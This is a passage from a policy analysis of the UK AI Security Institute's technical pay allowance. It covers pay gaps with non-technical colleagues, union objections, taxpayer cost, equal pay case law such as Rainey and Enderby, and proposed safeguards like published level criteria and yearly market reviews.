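AISI could learn most from the people who turned it down. If most of them cited pay and took jobs at around £170,000, a modest increase might win over many future candidates, but the same increase would make little difference if they took jobs at £500,000. If they dropped out because hiring was too slow, AISI would do better to spend the money on recruiters.

To judge the allowance properly, someone would need these figures for each level and year:

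- offers made and refused, with the candidates' reasons and the salary each one accepted elsewhere
- recruits' previous employers and salaries
- resignations, counted separately from contracts that expired and moves within government
- how long leavers had stayed, where they went, and what they said in exit interviews
- how long each vacancy took to fill

AISI probably already holds most of this information, except for some candidates' salaries. It could publish totals without identifying anyone. If it does not, a freedom of information request might obtain them.

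It would also be useful to compare AISI's researchers with other government staff. AISI's policy and operations staff share its mission and leaders but receive ordinary pay. If they left much more often than the researchers, that would be some evidence that the allowance helps retention, although the two groups have very different job opportunities outside government. The government's in-house AI team, i.AI, would be a better comparison because its staff have skills closer to the researchers' and much lower average pay. Its record of filling vacancies and keeping engineers would therefore be more informative.

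The clearest evidence would come from a change in the pay scale. If AISI raised salaries only at Levels 6 and 7, it could compare how many candidates accepted offers before and after, and check whether acceptances changed in the same way at Levels 4 and 5. Several years of figures would be more informative than one because the numbers are small. In a group of 100 people, a rise from 10 leavers one year to 15 the next could easily be chance.

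## Handling pay gaps between specialists and their colleagues

The AI Security Institute's technical allowance creates large pay gaps between colleagues. In 2026 the institute offered £44,620 to a pay specialist who would work on the allowance, less than a third of what it pays a Level 7 engineer. Those two jobs differ in seniority, but even when base salaries are similar, a technical recruit starts on nearly twice as much as a non-technical one.

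| Probable grade | Non-technical job at AISI | Starting salary | Technical level | Starting salary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEO | Pay and reward lead | £44,620 | Level 4 | £85,000 |
| Grade 7 | Strategy lead | £54,415 | Level 5 | £105,000 |
| Grade 6 | Head of finance and business services | £69,675 | Level 6 | £125,000 |

The technical salaries are for London and the others are probably national rates, which exaggerates each gap by a few thousand pounds.

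The AI Security Institute's director could earn less than many of its engineers. In June 2026 the institute advertised the post from £100,000, £5,000 below the start of Level 5, even though the UK government had already raised the minimum for directors to match the pay of engineers at that level. Promoted civil servants also normally get only the minimum for their new grade or a rise of up to 10%. A deputy director on £100,000 who became the institute's director would therefore get no more than £110,000 without special permission, £35,000 less than a Level 7 engineer.

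### Generalists with equal responsibility

The FDA, the senior officials' union, has objected for years to separate treatment for specialists. During the Brexit negotiations, its assistant general secretary, Naomi Cooke, complained that commercial and digital staff were "being treated very differently from others", as the FDA reported at the time. She thought this made it harder for senior civil servants to move between jobs. Specialists who would lose an allowance by moving to a policy job have a good reason not to move.

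The FDA union also dislikes the premium for outsiders, and once pointed to a 27.6% gap in median base pay between senior officials hired externally and those promoted from within. The Senior Salaries Review Body's *Forty-Eighth Annual Report on Senior Salaries* (2026) shows that a gap remains. About 24% of deputy directors hired from outside earn near or above the maximum for their grade, compared with 3% of those promoted internally.

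PCS, which represents many junior civil servants, is more concerned about people at the bottom of the pay scale. It accused the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) of dealing with pay problems in senior grades in 2025–26 instead of helping its lowest-paid staff. The same extra 0.5% was available that year for both low pay and scarce skills, so a department that spent it on engineers had less for its clerks.

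The review body replies that responsibility can no longer be the only basis for senior pay. It thinks people with the scarcest skills may need to earn more than many other senior leaders. The unions do not really dispute this. In May 2025, the FDA and Prospect, the specialists' union, wrote a joint letter blaming uncompetitive specialist pay for problems with recruitment and retention (Prospect, *Pay Remit 2025*). A year later, the FDA welcomed new flexibility for specialist pay but said it would "not be enough" (Civil Service World, *Civil servants to get 3.5% pay rise*).

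Both unions want pay progression for everyone else. This seems the right answer to the generalists' complaint, because cutting an engineer's allowance would not help a policy adviser who has spent six years near the bottom of the pay range.

### Managers paid less than their staff

Some deputy directors told the review body that they managed people who earned more than they did. This happens even without specialist allowances, because departments' Grade 6 pay ranges overlap with the bottom of senior civil service pay. In 2025, 22.3% of Grade 6 staff earned more than the £81,000 minimum for a deputy director. The review body found that many officials did not want promotion because any extra pay did not make up for the extra pressure.

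The government has started to reduce the overlap. Only 8.1% of Grade 6 staff earned more than £86,000, the minimum senior salary since April 2026. The Cabinet Office plans to raise the minimum of each senior pay range over three years, which would shorten the ranges by 30% to 40%.

This will not help much at AISI, where the overlap is far bigger. Every Level 6 researcher earns more than any deputy director on the ordinary scale, because a deputy director can earn at most £117,800 without the Cabinet Office's approval and Level 6 starts £7,200 higher.

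The usual defence of paying specialists more than their managers is that management and difficult technical work take different skills, and the technical skills may be scarcer. Technology companies often pay a leading engineer more than the engineer's manager. Government already does something similar for the commercial experts who negotiate and manage its large contracts. The Government Commercial Organisation employs these experts centrally and has most of its senior staff on its own pay scales. In April 2025 it paid commercial specialists at deputy director level £101,000 to £131,000, compared with an ordinary range of £81,000 to £117,800. Candidates' scores at an assessment centre help to determine which terms they get. Pay based partly on such an assessment is easier to defend to a poorly paid manager than an allowance with no published test.

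### Departments recruiting from each other

If one department pays developers £16,000 more than another does, some will move. PCS called for "pay equality across departments on the best possible terms" in its national claim for 2024–25. The review body also heard complaints that people in the same grade earned different amounts in different departments.

The evidence on senior staff is less alarming. In 2024–25, 13.9% of senior digital officials left the civil service and 17.3% left their department. Dunton (2026), in *Promotion avoidance, pay tourism and AI-generated applications*, treats the 17.3% as the share who moved to another department, but it includes people who left government altogether. So only about 3.4% moved between departments, slightly below the 3.9% for the whole senior civil service. Private employers therefore seem a much bigger threat than other departments. Developers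 in more junior grades may move between departments more often, since they can compare the framework's uneven allowances.

Recruitment firms described another way to get a rise, "pay tourism", in which an official leaves the civil service and returns as an outside candidate, who is free to negotiate pay. The firms said this was prevalent, but it can account for only a minority of senior appointments, because 79% of the 845 people who joined the senior civil service that year were promoted internally.

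A common pay scale would remove some of the incentive to move. But if it followed PCS's principle of the best terms available, every department would have to match pay at GDS or even AISI, which would be very expensive. If the scale were set lower, AISI's researchers might go back to industry.

### Cost to taxpayers

The government makes this objection most often. It asked the review body to keep the rise in the senior pay bill to 2.5% in 2026–27, and the review body accepts that high salaries at the top can influence pay demands elsewhere. The Institute for Government has found that the civil service pension in effect removes around half of the pay gap with the private sector, so comparing salaries alone exaggerates what specialists give up. AISI's researchers benefit less from the pension than most civil servants because their allowances don't count towards it.

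MPs have tended to worry more about not having specialists than about pay gaps. The committees that examined cyber security in 2025 and GCHQ's staffing in 2012 both criticised the government for losing specialists or failing to attract them.

The review body argues that low salaries can be a false economy. In real terms, the average senior civil servant's salary fell by 13% between 2015 and 2025, but the senior pay bill rose by 59%, to £993 million, mainly because the number of senior staff grew by more than 70%. Some managers had given jobs a higher grade than the work required, because the controls on grading and staff numbers were much looser than those on salaries. Paying one engineer an allowance is more honest than promoting them to a management grade, and it may well be cheaper.

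### Disputes over allowances

At the Intellectual Property Office, which grants patents, the staff who complained were the ones receiving allowances. Prospect's *Treat my allowances fairly!* petitions the office's board on behalf of digital staff, patent examiners and others whose allowances had not gone up since 2017, although ordinary pay rose each year. The union wanted the allowances to rise in line with the top of each pay range. The petition is undated but mentions high inflation, so it probably comes from the early 2020s. It is unclear whether the board agreed.

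The biggest recent dispute was about low pay. PCS asked DWP to submit a business case for spending more on its lowest-paid staff, and DWP refused. The union then balloted nearly 50,000 members on strike action between 19 January and 23 February 2026, according to Labour Outlook's *50000 DWP staff balloting for strikes in pay dispute* (2026). It said that 25,000 DWP staff in the three lowest grades would all be on the legal minimum wage from April. Specialist allowances are hard to defend to staff on that wage, although the dispute was not about them.

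PCS had held back from a national dispute a few months earlier, after the Cabinet Office said it was open to making civil service pay more coherent (Markson, 2025, *PCS decides against national pay campaign 'for now'*).

None of these disputes involved AISI. The Intellectual Property Office dispute is the most relevant to it, because AISI's total salaries have not risen since 2024 and its researchers could soon make the same complaint.

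### How an equal pay claim works

A pay gap can be unfair without being illegal. The Equality Act 2010 gives employees the right to the same contract terms as a colleague of the opposite sex who does equal work. It does not help a man who earns less than another man. A woman who brings a claim goes through these steps, and a man would do the same in reverse:

1. She chooses a comparator, a man who works for the same employer, usually at the same workplace.
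2. She shows that their work is equal. They may do much the same job, or a job evaluation may have given their jobs the same rating. Otherwise she can argue that the jobs are of equal value in terms of effort, skill and decision-making, and the tribunal may ask an independent expert to assess them.
3. The employer can defend itself under section 69 of the Act by proving that the gap is due to a material factor other than sex, such as a shortage of people with the man's skills.
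4. If she shows that this factor puts women at a particular disadvantage, the employer must also prove that the extra pay is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim.

If the defence fails, she gets the better terms and can usually recover up to six years' arrears in England and Wales.

The fourth step does not apply to every claim. In *Strathclyde Regional Council v Wallace* (1998), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, said the purpose of equal pay law was to end sex discrimination in pay, "not to achieve fair wages". An employer whose genuine reason for a pay gap has nothing to do with sex, directly or indirectly, does not have to prove that the reason is a good one.

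An employer also cannot usually make up for a lower salary with better benefits. XpertHR's *Equal pay* describes a 1988 case in which the House of Lords ruled that tribunals must compare each term of the contract separately. AISI could not defeat a claim by pointing out that non-technical staff's whole salary counts towards their pension.

### Two cases on scarce skills

The case most like AISI's is *Rainey v Greater Glasgow Health Board*, which the House of Lords decided in 1986 (reported in 1987). In 1980 the health service in Scotland began employing its own prosthetists, who fit artificial limbs, to do work previously done by private contractors. To get the service started, the government offered the contractors' staff the option of keeping their existing pay. About 20 accepted, all of them men.

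Elizabeth Rainey joined the same year without having worked for a contractor, so she started on the ordinary health service scale at £4,773. Alan Crumlin, who had similar qualifications and experience, had transferred on £6,680. By March 1983 the gap had grown from £1,907 to £2,790, largely because his union still negotiated his pay outside the health service's usual system.

Rainey lost in the House of Lords. An earlier court had ruled that only personal differences such as skill or length of service could justify unequal pay. Its senior judge, Lord Denning, had feared that employers would otherwise say, "I paid him more because he asked for more." The House of Lords thought this rule too narrow. The new service could not have started within a reasonable time without the contractors' staff, and the Lords accepted this as an objective reason to pay them more. They also saw good reason not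 to pay Rainey the same, because she was on the normal health service scale. A man who joined when she did received the same pay as her.

In *Enderby v Frenchay Health Authority* (1993), the European Union's Court of Justice considered how much of a pay gap a staff shortage can justify. Pamela Enderby, a senior speech therapist, earned £10,106 a year, while a pharmacist at a similar level earned £14,106. Almost all speech therapists were women, and most of the senior pharmacists were men. The court assumed that the jobs were of equal value and ruled that the employer had to justify such a gap if the statistics were sound.

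The employer could not justify the gap simply by showing that each profession had negotiated its pay separately. It could rely on a shortage of pharmacists, but only for the part of the gap that the shortage explained. For example, if the employer needed to pay pharmacists an extra £2,500 to recruit them, it would have to justify the remaining £1,500 another way. If nobody can work out the exact share, the tribunal must judge whether the shortage was important enough to justify all or part of the gap.

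An employer cannot use the market to justify every pay difference. North Yorkshire's council cut the pay of its school dinner staff, who were women, to compete with private caterers, although a job evaluation had rated their work as equal to that of better-paid men. The Court of Appeal accepted this as a market reason, but the House of Lords overturned that decision, according to The Independent's *Council's pay to school dinner ladies unfair* (1995). Paying more to attract a scarce engineer is much easier to defend than paying women less because other employers do.

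### Applying the law to AISI

Suppose a woman in the £44,620 pay job compares herself with a man who joins AISI as a Level 4 engineer on £85,000. They have the same employer, so he is a valid comparator. The jobs are too different to count as the same work, so she would have to show that they are of equal value. Their similar base salaries would help her, but a tribunal would look at what each job demands.

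If she succeeded, AISI would have to explain a gap of £40,380. About £2,735 of this is the difference in base salary, which probably reflects London pay, and the other £37,645 is the technical allowance. AISI would argue that it could not hire AI engineers without the allowance, and *Rainey* supports that argument, especially for the institute's first recruits in 2023.

Under *Enderby*, if women were much more common in AISI's non-technical jobs than in its technical ones, AISI would have to justify the size of the allowance as well as the decision to pay one. If its records showed that good engineers would accept £70,000, the shortage would justify only £22,645 of the allowance, and AISI would need another reason for the remaining £15,000.

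AISI would probably have little trouble defending the allowance for experienced AI researchers, since companies offer them several times as much. The allowance would be harder to defend for security and interface engineers, because other departments hire similar people for less. A claimant's lawyer might also point out that AISI was still building its evidence on pay in 2026.

Claims between technical staff are a greater risk. A woman at Level 5 who does much the same research as a man at Level 6 would start at least £10,000 below him, and she would not need to prove that two different jobs are of equal value. AISI might reply that he had more experience or would not have joined for less. Either reason could be valid, but AISI would need a record of it made at the time. The Court of Justice has also ruled that where a pay system completely lacks transparency and women earn less on average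 across a fairly large group, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate. AISI's system is not completely opaque, because it publishes its salaries, but it does not publish how it assigns staff to levels.

In their 2025 letter, the unions Prospect and the FDA asked for yearly pay progression that would not be automatic, and said that prohibiting it in the wider civil service also increased the risk of equal pay cases. Without progression, a difference in starting salaries can last for years, and it becomes a pay gap between men and women if more of the highly paid outside recruits are men.

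### Morale and resignations

Senior civil servants care a great deal about how their pay compares with their colleagues'. In a 2025 survey by the FDA and Prospect, reported by the Senior Salaries Review Body, 70% said that being paid in line with colleagues who did comparable work was one of the most important aspects of reward, while 61% said the same of being paid in line with people in similar jobs elsewhere. Nearly 270 of the 556 respondents commented on pay bands and the overlap with junior grades.

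The same survey found that morale had fallen for 65% of respondents over the previous year. But it covered only about 7% of senior civil servants, all of them union members, and unhappy people may have been more likely to reply. The government's own staff survey, which reached about 86% of senior civil servants, had much less negative results. Its engagement score was 75%, almost the same as in the two previous years, and satisfaction with pay and benefits had risen from 46% to 54% since 2023.

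The resignation rate among senior civil servants has also fallen, from a record 5.9% in 2022–23 to 3.7% in 2024–25. Of those who resigned and gave an exit interview, 70% said pay was a significant factor, though that is probably fewer than 70 people. Over the past nine years, leavers have increasingly mentioned whether they felt fairly treated.

Digital specialists resign much more often than their colleagues, even though they earn more. Their resignation rate rose slightly to 8.8% while the overall rate fell. The median digital director earned £140,000, compared with £117,600 for all directors. Paying specialists more than their colleagues is evidently not enough to keep those who could earn even more elsewhere.

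These figures don't measure how many generalists leave because a specialist colleague earns twice as much. They also cover only senior staff, while most of AISI's lower-paid employees are in more junior grades. The evidence suggests that people mind unexplained differences most. Senior officials complained to the review body that bonuses were opaque and sometimes divisive, even though the amounts were fairly small, and many said they would prefer pay progression.

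### Safeguards

An employer should be able to tell any member of staff why a job qualifies for extra pay and what someone must do to reach each level. The Home Office names the skill ratings that qualify for its retention allowance. Welsh Government's *Digital Data and Technology (DDaT) allowances* tells applicants that its allowance is tied to particular hard-to-fill roles. AISI could publish a page on each technical level, with examples of the work expected at that level. This would help candidates, as well as managers who later have to defend a decision.

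Publishing average pay for men and women, including allowances, would also be sensible wherever the groups are large enough to protect individuals' privacy. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, publishes similar figures for its annual pay rises. The FCA's *Pay review 2026* (2026) shows that women and men both received an average increase of 3.5%, while managers, technical specialists and directors received smaller increases than junior support staff.

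**Regular market review.** The employer should check every year what candidates accepted, what they turned down and what competitors pay. Without a review, allowances can lose value to inflation, as the Intellectual Property Office's frozen allowances did. Prospect's proposal to raise them in line with ordinary pay is simple and would have prevented this, but it would also raise an allowance after the shortage had eased, making the allowance harder to defend in an equal pay case. The employer has to be able to reduce the allowance for new recruits after a review, as well as increase it.

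The government's Pivotal Role Allowance for senior staff is a useful model for limiting how long allowances last. It belongs to the role, not the person, and departments must stop paying it when the holder leaves or the job is no longer critical. They must also report these allowances to the Cabinet Office every quarter. An AI unit could approve its allowances for three years at a time and decide on renewal a year before they end. If it no longer needed an allowance, it could reduce the payments gradually, since few people can easily absorb losing almost half their salary. The health service in Glasgow had no plan to phase out the difference between Rainey's pay and Crumlin's, and the gap kept growing.

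Technical staff need a way to earn more without becoming managers, and AISI's levels largely provide this up to £145,000. Its generalists also need a way to earn more as their expertise grows. The review body argues that when employers do not reward growing expertise, people chase promotion instead and change jobs too often. The Welsh Government moves its Grade 7 staff up through four pay points, which in April 2025 ran from £61,098 to £73,057. AISI cannot copy this on its own, because the Cabinet Office forbids departments to introduce automatic progression. Until that changes, AISI can at most create senior posts that good finance and policy officers can realistically win, and pay its managers well above the minimum where the rules allow.
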